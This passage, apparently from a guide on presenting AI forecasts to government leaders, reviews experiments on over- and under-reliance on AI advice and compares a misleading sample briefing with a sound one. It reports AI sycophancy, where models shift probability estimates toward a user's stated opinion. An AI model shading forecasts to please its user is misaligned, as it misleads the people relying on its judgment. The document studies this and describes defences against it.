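People switched in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. With an AI teammate, the estimated chance of switching was 20 per cent for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25 per cent for those with a moderate amount, and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this pattern as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding of it. They conclude that novices tend to avoid AI advice, people with some knowledge rely on it too much, and those with the most knowledge come closest to relying on it appropriately.

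The main measure does not fully support that conclusion, because it counts changed answers whether or not the advice was right. A drop from 25 to 16 per cent could reflect better judgment or more stubbornness. Another result does suggest better judgment. Among people who had done badly in practice, accuracy in using the AI's advice rose from about 50 to nearly 70 per cent as their AI background increased. But few people were at the top of the scale, and only 25 of the 9,000 answered both questions about AI fully correctly.

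Skill at the task also mattered. People who misidentified every practice aircraft changed their answers on AI advice more than 25 per cent of the time, compared with 18 per cent for those with perfect scores. This is sensible, since skilled people have less to gain from advice. But people with below-average trust in AI took little notice of whether the algorithm had been extensively tested, which suggests that a minister who distrusts AI in general may dismiss even a strong forecasting record.

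Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 young people from the earlier survey who had attended university. The comparison used only the easier rounds with AI advice, in which a careful participant could check the answer against a guide.

| | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Followed wrong advice, as a share of all easier AI rounds | 9.0% | 3.9% |
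| Followed wrong advice, as a share of rounds where the advice was wrong (model estimate) | 18.2% | 8.3% |
| "Rejected" right advice, as a share of all easier AI rounds | 45.1% | 44.4% |

The top row understates over-reliance because it includes rounds in which the AI's advice was right and over-reliance was impossible. When the AI was wrong, nearly one in five members of the public followed its advice, compared with about one in twelve cadets.

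Kahn and colleagues conclude from the bottom row that both groups were much more likely to reject right advice than to accept wrong advice. However, the 45 per cent appears to include every unchanged answer, even those that already agreed with the advice, which are not rejections. The advice was right in about half of the rounds, so the figure implies that people kept their initial answer in roughly nine out of ten of those. Since the cadets had identified 77 per cent of the aircraft correctly during practice, most of their unchanged answers were probably right to begin with. The experiment therefore provides good evidence that the cadets over-relied less than the public, but little evidence of how often either group under-relied.

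The study also can't establish why the cadets did better. West Point teaches its students about AI, but these cadets were volunteers, scored higher in practice than the public (77 against 52 per cent), and took the test three years later than the public did. The gap remained after statistical adjustment for practice scores and AI background, though other differences between the groups could still explain it. The cadets paid more attention to the AI's or analyst's credentials. They switched nearly twice as often when their teammate was described as having extensive testing as when it was described as still in training. The description made almost no difference to the public.

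### Soldiers deciding whether to use force

*Black Box Warfare* (2026) reports two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, using a replica of an AI system that supports military targeting decisions. The experiments showed "strong evidence of algorithmic aversion" rather than over-reliance, especially when a strike would cause a lot of collateral damage. These details come from the paper's abstract, which the security technologist Schneier (2026) reproduces in *AI for Military Support*.

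*The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) describes a study that Shereshevsky conducted with two other researchers. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the AI system. The gap disappeared when participants got more detailed information, and the researchers found no automation bias.

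This shows that participants preferred human sources, but not necessarily that they relied too little on AI. Neither account indicates whether the recommended strikes were justified, and if human officers are better at judging the danger to civilians, the participants were right to prefer them. The result also concerns approving an attack, and people who would refuse to do that on an AI's recommendation may still accept its advice to stockpile fuel.

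In an Australian experiment, AI advice had no detectable effect. Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, had 81 military cadets and trainee officers watch video clips as the gunner of a remote weapon. In each clip of about 20 seconds, a stranger approached or walked past a friendly soldier, sometimes carrying a weapon and sometimes a phone or camera. Participants were allowed to shoot only after positively identifying hostile intent. Some clips had labels like those of an AI vision system, and some of these labels were wrong.

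What the stranger was carrying affected how often participants made the correct decision, but the labels, whether right or wrong, made no statistically significant difference. Dobos and colleagues suggest that participants trusted what they saw themselves. The researchers had also warned participants that the labels could be wrong, which may have led some to ignore the labels. The study had only 81 participants, so its estimates are too imprecise to rule out a moderate effect of the labels in either direction.

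The most plausible reason the Australian cadets ignored the AI is that they could look at the video themselves. That reason doesn't apply to the port minister, who can't observe next month's blockade and can compare the forecast only with other opinions.

### Security professionals in simulated crises

Christopher Whyte of Virginia Commonwealth University has studied people whose jobs are closer to those of a minister's staff. Almost 700 homeland security and emergency management professionals in the United States and three European countries took part in one of Whyte's simulations, in which a foreign government was interfering in their country. The university's Wilder School warns that AI can upend how such professionals think about their own abilities and change how they respond to emergencies.

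In two other large simulations, military and policy professionals faced a crisis with no AI, with AI as a decision aid, or with AI that could make decisions itself. According to the VCU Wilder School, participants whose AI could make decisions hesitated, felt less certain and asked for more intelligence. Those who had AI only as an aid behaved much as people normally do in a crisis.

*Artificial Intelligence and the “Great Machine” Problem* (Whyte, 2025) reports similar wariness among American national security decision makers when they saw AI tools shaping important events. This caution disappeared among those who believed that AI could fully replace them in their work, and their education did less to make their choices prudent.

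These simulations tested how people behave when AI is involved in a crisis, not whether they follow its advice. They suggest the port minister would be less uneasy about a forecast than about a system that could order the fuel itself. They also give reason to worry about an official who already thinks the AI could do the whole job, because that official may be the one who passes the forecast on.

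### Forecasts from an organisation's AI

In the experiment most like the port case, Liu and Sinchaisri had 69 people on a university course play city managers and forecast quantities such as the number of applications for a municipal grant. Participants made an initial forecast, saw a recommendation labelled as coming from the city's own AI system, a personal AI assistant or a human expert, and then made a final forecast. The researchers had written all the recommendations in advance.

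They calculated the weight of advice in two ways:

| Source of advice | All rounds pooled | Averaged person by person |
|---|---|---|
| City's AI system | 0.65 | 0.38 |
| Personal AI assistant | 0.55 | 0.41 |
| Human expert | 0.55 | 0.44 |

The pooled method gives more weight to rounds in which the advice was far from the participant's initial forecast. The person-by-person method weights each participant equally and leaves out rounds in which the advice and the initial forecast were almost the same. The city's AI ranks first by one method and last by the other, and the differences between sources in the person-by-person averages are not statistically significant. The pooled estimate of 0.65 is also imprecise, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.42 to 0.79. The experiment therefore shows that people move a substantial part of the way towards advice from either an organisation's AI or an expert,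 but not that they prefer the AI.

If the port minister started at 50 per cent and gave the forecast of 20 per cent a weight of 0.65, the minister's final estimate would be about 30 per cent. With a weight of 0.38, it would be about 39 per cent. In both cases the minister would have moved towards the advisor's forecast but would still consider a blockade much more likely than the advisor does.

Participants may have done better if they had moved further toward the AI recommendations. In one set of rounds, they saw recommendations from both AI systems, and the average of the two missed the true answer by a mean of 25.0. Participants mixed in their own forecasts and missed by 30.3. This may not be true of real advice, because the researchers chose how accurate the recommendations were.

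A minister may also ask a chatbot. When participants saw recommendations from the city's AI and a personal assistant, they gave the city's AI a weight of 0.37, the assistant 0.28 and their own forecast 0.35. If the minister's chatbot answered 40 per cent, those weights would produce a final estimate of about 36 per cent.

Small obstacles affected whether people consulted the assistant. When participants had to type a four-character code within ten seconds to see its advice, they got the advice in 51 per cent of rounds. With ten-character codes, and sometimes only eight seconds, they got it in 25 per cent. Across all rounds that needed a code, 20 of 69 people never consulted the assistant and 3 always did. An advisor therefore can't easily guess whether a particular minister has had a second opinion.

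Liu and Sinchaisri also work out how an advisor could exaggerate its recommendation to offset the reader's initial opinion and any rival advice. The port advisor would have to report about 4 per cent to move a minister's estimate from 50 to 20 per cent, if the minister gives its advice a weight of 0.65. They tested a simple version in which the city's AI erred by the same amount as the personal assistant, but in the opposite direction. Participants' average error was 24.9 with this adjustment and 30.3 without it, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.28).

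The port advisor shouldn't try this. The researchers could calculate the adjustment only because they knew the right answers. A minister who believed the 4 per cent figure would expect a loss of only 8 million and would see no reason to spend 30 million to prevent it. The false figure would also make the advisor's forecasting record useless.

### Why people rely on AI more in some conditions

Older research was just as divided. *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) describes experiments on logic problems in which people agreed more with an argument when it came from an "expert system" than when the same argument came from a human. They still preferred the system's arguments after seeing it make mistakes. Liu and Sinchaisri cite other work in which people relied less on an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes. Logg and colleagues are not surprised that results vary, because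 the people, the advice and the purpose differ so much between studies.

*Expertise* can increase or decrease reliance on AI advice, depending on what the person is expert in. People who are good at a task tend to take less advice, which is sensible if they are right about their ability. Horowitz and Kahn cite research in which overconfident people rejected good AI advice, while others blamed themselves for a poor system's mistakes and kept relying on it. Expertise in AI seems to help people judge when to follow its advice, though there is less evidence for this. A minister with decades in politics and little experience of AI could be overconfident in their judgment of a neighbouring country and still be easily impressed by the AI advisor.

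High stakes made the Israeli participants more reluctant to use AI information, and Whyte's professionals hesitated when AI had authority to act. In both cases, following the AI meant taking or allowing a drastic step. None of these experiments tested a choice where following the AI's advice was the cautious option. The port minister could lose 200 million by doing nothing, so high stakes might make the minister more willing to act on a warning.

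*Time pressure* usually makes people rely more on automation because they have less time to check it. In Horowitz and Kahn's experiment, people switched their answers on AI advice about 3.5 percentage points more often in the harder rounds. Those rounds always came last and varied both the time limit and how much of the aircraft was visible, so the increase can't be attributed to time pressure alone. Stress can also have the opposite effect, as when the crew of the USS *Vincennes* rejected their system's correct identification of an airliner.

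An advisor's past reliability can lead people to rely on it too much. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found people made more automation-bias errors with a consistently very accurate tool than with one whose accuracy varied. Checking a tool seems like a waste of time when it is almost always right.

Trusting an accurate system isn't always a mistake, even when its users miss its errors. Suppose one system is wrong 20 times in 100, and its wary users catch 15 of the errors. Another is wrong twice in 100, and its trusting users catch neither error. The wary users still act on five errors, while the trusting users act on two. Trust becomes dangerous when the rare errors are the most harmful, or when people extend it to a new kind of question. The port advisor has a good record on elections and summits, so the minister may stop checking its work just before its first naval forecast, but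 that record may not apply to naval questions.

An organisation's procedures can also cause over-reliance, even when nobody involved is biased. Horowitz and Kahn describe two accidents in 2003 in which the Patriot missile system's automated identification failed, contributing to three deaths. The military's established practice was to default to the automated settings. A ministry could create a similar default by copying the AI's probability into every briefing and requiring officials to justify any change in writing.

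### How far the evidence applies to a minister

The experiments with the clearest right and wrong answers are the least like a minister's work. Participants looked at an aircraft or a stranger for a few seconds and chose between two answers, one of which was correct. Horowitz and Kahn defend using the general public because relatively junior personnel identify aircraft, rather than elites in the White House. That is a fair defence, but it is also a reason not to apply the results to a head of government.

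The port minister also has more options than the participants in the aircraft experiments, who could only keep or change an answer. The minister can wait a week, ask an ally about escorts or buy half the fuel. A request for more information could be a reasonable use of the forecast or a way to avoid a decision, and the measures of reliance above don't distinguish between the two. For the port, the greater danger might be an advisor that fails to give a warning. The aircraft experiments couldn't detect such errors of omission, because people who got no advice had no chance to revise their answers.

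Ministers rarely decide alone. Chivvis and Kavanagh (2024), in *How AI Might Affect Decisionmaking in a National Security Crisis*, argue that AI would affect the speed of decisions, officials' perceptions and groupthink among a president's advisers. Their argument is plausible, but it isn't based on an experiment. Kahn and colleagues suggest studying teams in the laboratory next. A cabinet might correct one member's misplaced faith in the AI, or several members might each take the others' silence to mean that someone had checked the AI's advice.

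The technology has also changed a great deal since Horowitz and Kahn surveyed the public in 2022, before chatbots were in common use. Their AI teammate gave a one-line identification, while a current model can explain a forecast, answer objections and adapt its case to the person it is talking to. People may rely on such a system more than the older results suggest, or they may use the conversation to find its weaknesses. The percentages from the aircraft experiments are therefore a poor guide to how a minister would respond today, but skill, stakes and past reliability probably still matter.

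Participants in these experiments usually saw the advice themselves, while a minister often gets it through an official. Suppose both the minister and the official initially think an event has a 50 per cent chance of happening, and the AI forecasts 20 per cent. If the official gives the AI's forecast a weight of 0.65, the official's estimate falls to about 30 per cent. If the minister then gives the official's estimate a weight of 0.55, the minister's estimate falls to about 39 per cent, and the AI's forecast has only just over a third of the weight in it. But the official might instead pass on the 20 per cent without mentioning that it came from an AI. The minister would then trust it as the official's own estimate, and a survey of the minister's attitude to AI would not reveal this.

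## Present the forecast so that the leader can judge it

If the port minister puts the chance of a blockade at 50 per cent and the AI forecasts about 20, the way the AI presents its forecast can affect how far the minister moves towards it. Researchers have tried to stop people from following bad AI advice by using warnings, hedges, explanations and other techniques. Several of these work, but only because people then follow less AI advice overall, whether good or bad.

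*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) uses the stricter standard of appropriate reliance, under which a technique is useful if it helps the minister reject bad forecasts without rejecting good ones.

### Three techniques tested on 400 people

*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) applied this standard in an online experiment with 400 people. Each person answered two logic questions from the American law school entrance test and estimated how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in two jars. They answered alone, saw advice from the language model GPT-4o, and answered again. About half of the advice was deliberately bad.

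One group saw plain advice. The others saw it with one of three changes:

- a *disclaimer*, which reminded them to verify the information
- *highlighting*, which coloured the words the model had been least sure of
- an *implicit answer*, which argued for an answer without stating it, so that readers had to work it out

Bo and colleagues looked only at cases where a person's first answer differed from the advice. They calculated

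appropriate reliance ratio = share of right advice followed / share of wrong advice followed

A ratio of 1 means that people follow wrong advice as readily as right advice. Higher is better, but the ratio can flatter a technique that puts people off advice altogether. Someone who follows 10 per cent of right advice and 5 per cent of wrong advice scores 2, despite rejecting nine-tenths of the good advice. The results for the logic questions therefore need all three columns:

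| Presentation | Followed right advice | Rejected wrong advice | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain advice | 66% | 44% | 1.17 |
| Disclaimer | 71% | 56% | 1.62 |
| Highlighting | 52% | 62% | 1.35 |
| Implicit answer | 58% | 63% | 1.54 |

People rejected wrong advice more often with all three techniques. With highlighting and implicit answers, they also seemed to follow correct advice less often, though those drops could be due to chance. Only the disclaimer significantly improved the ratio, and no technique did so for the jars. The disclaimer's result came from one of twelve such comparisons and had a p-value of 0.04, so it may also be due to chance.

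In the jar task, readers moved towards helpful advice less often when the answer was implicit and they had to do the last step of the calculation themselves. They did so 67 per cent of the time, compared with 91 per cent for plain advice. Many probably didn't bother with that step.

The even mix of good and bad advice also makes caution look better than it would be with a good advisor. By the table's figures, people made the right choice in about 57 per cent of disagreements when highlighting was used and 55 per cent when the advice was plain. If the advice had been right in nine out of ten disagreements, and people had followed good advice and rejected bad advice at the same rates, those figures would be 53 per cent with highlighting and 64 per cent without. The best AI forecasters now match the best people on many public questions, so a technique that mainly makes leaders wary of advice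 could easily do harm.

Asking the minister "Are you sure?" would be a poor check. On the logic questions, people's confidence rose more when they were wrong to follow or reject the advice than when they were right to.

### Ask for the leader's own estimate first

Everyone in that experiment answered alone before seeing the advice, which may have protected them. A reader who sees the AI's figure first may start from it and adjust only slightly, which psychologists call anchoring. Writing down a figure and a reason for it before seeing the forecast gives the minister something to compare it with.

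Yan (2026), in *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, ran an experiment with 240 trainee teachers at a Chinese university. They read classroom scenarios and chose a teaching plan and a reason for it. One group chose before seeing an AI recommendation and could then revise, while another saw the recommendation first. Half of the twelve recommendations contained a deliberate but plausible mistake.

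| | Own judgment first | AI first |
|---|---|---|
| Correct after misleading advice | 53.5% | 37.3% |
| Copied misleading advice completely | 25.8% | 46.8% |
| Correct after good advice | 65.2% | 66.2% |

This is close to the ideal result. The group that judged first was harmed much less by bad advice and showed little sign of benefiting less from good advice. A smaller benefit is still possible, because the group's odds of a correct answer after good advice could have been anywhere from 40 per cent lower to 13 per cent higher.

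*The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) found a similar pattern when people judged whether defendants were guilty. Wrong AI assessments reduced accuracy most when participants saw them before making their own judgment. The paper also describes an earlier experiment by Green and Chen that is closer to the minister's task. People estimated the probability, from 0 to 100, that a defendant would miss a court date or be arrested before trial. They were most accurate when they made an estimate before seeing the algorithm's.

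Governments often use the opposite order. In Catalonia, officials see a prisoner's risk rating from a system called RisCanvi and then confirm or change it. They disagree with it 3.2 per cent of the time, although only about two in ten of the prisoners it rates as high risk go on to reoffend. The second figure covers only prisoners rated as high risk, so it doesn't show how often officials should disagree. But the officials never have to form their own view, which makes a bad rating harder to notice.

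Order made less difference in a trial with 70 American doctors. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) compared doctors who consulted a customised version of GPT-4 from the start of each case with doctors who first wrote down their own diagnoses. The first group averaged 85 per cent and the second 82 per cent, which is not a significant difference, though the first group did significantly better on the final diagnosis and next steps. The AI alone scored at least as well as either group did with its help, so the doctors had little bad advice to resist. The port advisor has never forecast a blockade and its first attempt could be badly wrong, so the minister's own estimate is more valuable here.

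The main drawback is that people may cling to what they have written. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found that each extra point of confidence in a first answer, on a five-point scale, was associated with 42 per cent lower odds of switching to the AI's answer. That analysis covered only 27 people, all of whom gave a first answer, so it can't show that writing the answer down made them less willing to switch. The advisor can still reduce the risk by keeping the minister's figure private, because a minister who has told the cabinet "50 per cent" will find it harder to move to 20.

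### Keep the leader's view out of the AI's forecast

The AI should make its forecast before it sees the minister's figure. Everett and colleagues told their AI to analyse each case independently before considering the doctor's answers, but those answers were in the same message. The AI's supposedly independent list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses in 48 per cent of a sample of 58 cases. This happened 3 per cent of the time when the AI had not seen the doctor's answers.

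Researchers call this tendency to agree with the user *sycophancy*. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites a 2025 study of medical and mathematical questions in which models changed a right answer to a wrong one in 14.7 per cent of cases after the user disagreed.

Newer models are still sycophantic when they estimate probabilities. *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) asked nine models for estimates with and without a statement of the user's opinion or financial interest. It measured how far the average estimate moved towards the user's side, as a share of the distance it could have moved. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 moved 9 per cent of the way, Claude Opus 5.5 moved 10 and Kimi K3 moved 20. The most sycophantic model moved 35 per cent.

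These averages give a sense of scale, though they can't predict how much a particular forecast would change. If the minister expects a blockade, a 10 per cent shift would raise the port forecast from 20 to 28 per cent. A 35 per cent shift would raise it to 48, and a minister who already put the chance at 50 would think the AI had independently confirmed that view. If the minister didn't want to spend the 30 million, the same 35 per cent shift could lower the forecast to 13 per cent.

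The minister is unlikely to notice if an AI advisor shades a forecast toward what the minister already believes. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) cites research showing that people trust and accept advice more readily when it fits their existing beliefs.

Some movement may be reasonable, because the minister has spoken to the neighbour's ambassador and may know something that the AI doesn't. *BASIL* (2025) separates this effect from flattery by comparing a model's response to the user's opinion with its response to the same opinion from someone else. Suppose the port forecast is 20 per cent with no opinion in the file, 23 per cent when the file includes an experienced diplomat's opinion that there will be a blockade, and 29 per cent when the same opinion is attributed to the minister, who is reading the forecast. In log-odds, the diplomat's opinion moves the forecast by 0.18, and attributing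 it to the minister adds another 0.31, which is flattery if the two people are equally well informed.

The safest course is to make the forecast before anyone reveals what the minister prefers. The advisor should word the question neutrally, start a new session, and leave the minister's notes and speeches out of the file. It should then save the forecast, with the time and the evidence used, before the minister sees it. If the minister has relevant information, staff can add the ambassador's words without the minister's conclusion, run the forecast again, and keep both figures. This also helps expose officials who slant the number themselves. Telling the model to ignore the minister's opinion is not enough, as the doctors' trial showed.

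### Hedges and disclaimers

Many AI systems express doubt in the first person, as in "I'm not sure, but...". *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) describes a 2024 experiment by Kim and colleagues in which such hedges made people less confident in the answers and less likely to accept them.

An experiment with 210 people suggests when a hedge can help. Participants watched recordings of a puzzle in which a human told an AI which pieces to place. Most couldn't see which piece the AI had chosen. Those who read only its usual message accepted 78 per cent of wrong moves and couldn't tell them from right ones. When the AI described the piece precisely and expressed doubt about its wrong moves, people accepted 36 per cent of wrong moves and still accepted 74 per cent of right ones.

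However, the researchers placed those hedges themselves, knowing which moves were wrong. Hedges based on the AI's own uncertainty could do more harm than good, because that uncertainty was only slightly better than chance at identifying wrong moves.

In the port example, adding "I'm not sure" to "I estimate 20 per cent" would not help, because the 20 per cent already expresses uncertainty and a minister might discount it a second time. It would be more useful for the system to say that nobody has tested it on naval disputes, since that caveat is specific to this forecast and would not apply to one about an election.

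A general disclaimer has the same weakness as a vague hedge. If the same one appears under every forecast, it can't help the minister decide which forecasts to doubt. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews research on AI advisors that organisations offer to their users, and finds the weakest and most mixed evidence for general warnings. For example, the standard notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how medical students used its diagnostic advice. Bo and colleagues found that their disclaimer did better on the logic questions, but they warn that people may learn to ignore a fixed message.

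### Explanations, sources and the system's record

Blanchard and colleagues report that explanations alone can make people rely more on both right and wrong answers, even though an explanation should let readers spot faulty reasoning. They also report that source citations tend to reduce reliance on wrong answers. They suggest that sources make an answer easier to check, while an explanation may only make it feel complete.

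*Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) tested a forecasting system with nurses and shift planners. Participants generally liked the system's explanations, but these did not significantly change how often they accepted its advice. A ministry that asks only whether leaders find explanations helpful would therefore learn little about the explanations' effect on decisions.

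Participants also often misread the system's 95 per cent forecast ranges, and the ranges made them less confident in their decisions. The port advisor's range of 10 to 35 per cent could cause similar problems, so before the briefing the advisor can ask someone in the minister's office to explain the range in their own words.

The advisor should support its most important claims with sources that staff can check in minutes. For a claim that a neighbouring country is refitting its patrol ships, the source might be a dated photograph. Assembling sources takes time and doesn't prevent mistakes unless someone checks them, so one official should be responsible for checking the two or three that affect the estimate most.

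The system's track record can also help readers decide how much weight to give a forecast. Poelitz and colleagues cite research in which an AI's stated confidence affected whether people believed its answers, but the accuracy people had observed had a stronger effect on whether they accepted those answers. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), showing the AI's confidence in each case helped people match their reliance more closely to its correctness, though they still tended to follow it when it was wrong.

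An overall accuracy figure could mislead the minister, because success in forecasting elections may not carry over to blockades. Describing where a system tends to fail is a more promising method, as Blanchard and colleagues point out. In experiments on three kinds of task, such descriptions helped people catch errors and rely on the AI more appropriately. The port advisor already does this in the note on its record, where it discloses that its political forecasts have run high and that its correction is untested on naval crises.

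### A rival forecast or the strongest case against

Showing the minister a second answer might stop them from treating the first as the only reasonable one. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested showing people an AI model's two leading answers to 122 questions on which the model had low confidence. This made people much more accurate on the 46 questions the model had answered correctly, but gave no meaningful gain on the 76 it had got wrong. People who saw the model's output adopted its wrong answers more often than not.

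In the experiment, people also answered smaller parts of a question without seeing the model's answers, and this did not produce the same imbalance. Before reading the AI's forecast, the minister's staff could similarly estimate how likely an ally is to send naval escorts.

A rival forecast is more useful if it comes from a source likely to make different mistakes. The five AI forecasts for the port ranged from 18 to 35 per cent, but all five were based on the same file. Several AI opinions may also pressure a reader to conform, a risk that *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) set out to study. A retired naval officer who hasn't seen the forecasts would be a better source, though this would take a few hours' work and perhaps a security clearance.

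The advisor can also set out the strongest case against its own forecast. The doctors' trial comes closest to testing this, because the AI listed its disagreements with the doctor and criticised both sets of answers. Doctors who had first worked alone improved from 75 to 82 per cent. But the AI's answers alone may explain the improvement, because doctors who started with the AI did no worse overall, even though the criticism was optional for them.

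A counter-argument can also do harm, because a language model can write a persuasive case against a sound forecast, and the minister may remember the writing better than the evidence. The advisor should limit the counter-argument to facts that would change the estimate. For the port, one such fact is that 3 of the 12 most similar crises led to a blockade, which is the best reason to think the estimate is too low.

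### Withhold an estimate that has no basis

Sometimes the advisor should give no number, because people become much less willing to admit that they don't know something when an AI supplies an answer. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) describes an experiment with 853 people. Participants without AI advice declined to give a judgment 35 per cent of the time, compared with 1 per cent for those who received it. Paying people for accuracy raised the second figure only to 7 per cent. A baseless forecast could therefore end a useful discussion of what the ministry doesn't know.

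A leader might also lose patience with an advisor that sometimes has nothing to offer. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, tested this with 455 people who made eight personal finance decisions. Participants chose an option, saw a message from the AI and could then change their minds. For one group, the AI advised every time. For the other, it showed "No advice available" on two randomly selected decisions, and the instructions had explained that it would advise when it judged its input to be beneficial. Both groups received advice on the last two decisions, and the researchers measured how often people switched to the recommended option:

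| | AI always advised | AI sometimes withheld advice |
|---|---|---|
| Self-rated experts | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Everyone else | 73.4% | 68.1% |

Selective advice made the self-rated experts more receptive. It seemed to make the others slightly less receptive, though that drop could be due to chance. People's actual accuracy on the tasks had no detectable effect on how they responded to selective advice. A minister with decades in politics may well respond like the self-rated experts, while a new appointee may want a figure every time.

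Experts seem to have stayed more receptive to advice when the AI gave it selectively. When their first choices were poor, those who always received advice accepted it 56.7 per cent of the time early on and 41.4 per cent later, even though all of it was sound. Among those who received selective advice, acceptance rose slightly, from 60.6 to 67.2 per cent. Wolczynski and colleagues attribute the difference to the effort of repeatedly weighing advice, and the experts did report less mental burden when the AI was selective. But in their analysis, lower burden accounts for only 2.3 percentage points of the overall 15-point gap in acceptance, so other causes probably matter more.

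Because the AI never gave bad advice, the experiment can't show whether selective advice helps people reject bad advice. The self-rated experts did give more correct final answers under selective advice, relative to everyone else, but they could only improve by accepting more of the advice. The results therefore suggest that people may still listen to an advisor that withholds some estimates, but they don't show that leaders will judge the remaining estimates better.

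The port advisor has enough evidence for a low-confidence blockade forecast. But if the minister asks whether the neighbour would fire on an escorted ship, and none of the 40 past crises involved escorts, the advisor may have no basis for a number. It should then explain why it gives none, because the minister could take an unexplained silence as reassurance. It should write: "We can't estimate this, because we have found no comparable case. The navy's assessment would be a better guide."

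### Time and tired readers

Presenting a forecast this way may give a busy minister more to read, but the delay can be small. In the doctors' trial, cases took an average of 631 seconds when the AI went first and 688 when the doctor did. Among doctors who followed the instructions, the gap was 92 seconds. That delay matters little for a decision about the next 180 days, though it would be far too long for a warship's crew with an aircraft approaching.

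Some of these steps also matter more when the leader is short of time. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists gave AI advice about half the weight in their final estimates, and it seemed to influence them more under time pressure. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) similarly argues that people may accept a model's output unchecked when a task demands more thought than they can spare.

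The stronger objection is that a minister who has to read a disclaimer, a hedge, an explanation, two rival forecasts and a rebuttal may get tired and give up on the whole report. The self-rated experts in the finance experiment grew tired of good advice within about fifteen minutes. Wolczynski and colleagues also cite a hospital study in which radiologists in two of three departments stopped using AI results in their final judgments because weighing them took too much effort.

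The ministry should therefore have staff do most of the work before the briefing. They can finalize the forecast, check its sources and compile its track record, so that the minister only has to give one figure and a reason. For routine weekly forecasts, even that may be too much work. For decisions that must be made within minutes, the ministry should decide in advance which kinds of forecast have proved reliable enough to act on.

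### The options ranked by strength of evidence

1. **Record the leader's estimate first.** Experiments on several tasks show that this limits the damage from bad advice, with no clear loss when the advice is good.
2. **Fix the forecast before the AI learns the leader's view.** Tests show that AI systems shift towards their users, and that keeping the user's view from them makes their answers more independent. The tests did not measure leaders' decisions.
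3. **Give sources and describe where the system fails.** Both can help people to catch errors, but the evidence comes from a small number of studies on other tasks.
4. **Withhold baseless estimates.** One good experiment found that self-rated experts became more receptive, but it included no bad advice.
5. **Offer a rival forecast or the case against.** The idea is plausible, but a second answer from the same model didn't help when the model was wrong.
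6. **Add a general disclaimer.** It is cheap, and the results are weak and mixed.
7. **Add a first-person hedge or an explanation alone.** Badly placed hedges can do more harm than good, and explanations can raise reliance on good and bad advice alike.

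## Write the briefing, tie it to the decision and keep score

The port advisor has an estimate, a range and reasons for its low confidence, and the minister has privately written down 50 per cent. The advisor now has to fit its findings on one page that a busy person will read and that officials can pass on without changing its meaning.

### Two briefings on the same evidence

A hurried official, or a language model asked for something punchy, might produce this:

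> **Blockade threat to the port: act now**
>
> There is a 62 per cent chance that the neighbour will blockade the port. Advanced AI analysis of 1,000 scenarios confirms this, with a margin of error of only 3 points. Five leading AI models agree that the threat is serious. The crisis will begin with a collision at sea. Within days the neighbour will announce safety inspections, tankers will queue outside the port and insurers will withdraw cover. A blockade would cost us 200 million. Preparations would cost only 30 million and save an expected 94 million. Some uncertainty remains, as with any forecast, but delay would be irresponsible. We recommend that you approve the full 30 million today.

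A sound briefing on the same evidence could look like this:

> **Will the neighbour blockade the port by 28 August?**
>
> **Question.** We will count it as a blockade if, between 1 March and 28 August, the neighbour's ships begin to stop or turn back most merchant traffic and keep doing so for seven days. Inspections that only delay ships don't count.
>
> **Estimate.** We put the chance at about 20 per cent (unlikely), and news in the coming weeks could plausibly move it to anywhere from 10 to 35 per cent. This assumes the government makes no preparations.
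>
> **Confidence.** We have low confidence in this estimate. We found only 40 comparable crises, 6 of which led to a blockade, and nobody has tested our forecasts on naval disputes.
>
> **Simulation.** Language models played out an invented crisis 1,000 times. This drew our attention to one route that naval and insurance specialists consider feasible, in which safety inspections lead insurers to withdraw cover. The runs can't show how likely a real blockade is, so we did not use them in the estimate.
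>
> **Main assumption.** We assume this forecast runs too high, as our past forecasts on political questions have, so we lowered it from 26 to 20 per cent.
>
> **Best case against us.** Three of the 12 most similar crises led to a blockade. If we had started from those alone, our estimate would be about 32 per cent.
>
> **Signs to watch.** A firm promise of naval escorts from an ally would lower the estimate towards 10 per cent. A call-up of reserve crews for the neighbour's patrol ships would raise it towards 35 per cent. We expect the ally's answer within three weeks.
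>
> **Next update.** We will update this page on 8 March, or within a day of either event. The head of the forecasting team is responsible for it.

The problem with the first draft is how it uses its numbers, which are all correct.

| First draft | Second draft | Why the difference matters |
|---|---|---|
| The title is an instruction | The title is a question | The minister can weigh the evidence before meeting a conclusion |
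| No deadline and no definition | A date and a test for what counts | Without these, nobody can score the forecast |
| "62 per cent" | "About 20 per cent" | The first figure counts simulation runs |
| "Margin of error of only 3 points" | 10 to 35 per cent, with the events that could move it | The 3 points cover only chance variation between runs |
| "Five leading AI models agree" | 40 past crises and an untested method | All five models put the chance at 35 per cent or lower |
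| One story, told as the future | One route, checked by specialists | The story makes a blockade easier to picture, not more likely |
| "Some uncertainty remains" | Two reasons for low confidence | The first phrase would fit any forecast |
| "Approve the full 30 million today" | No recommendation | The choice depends on more than the forecast |

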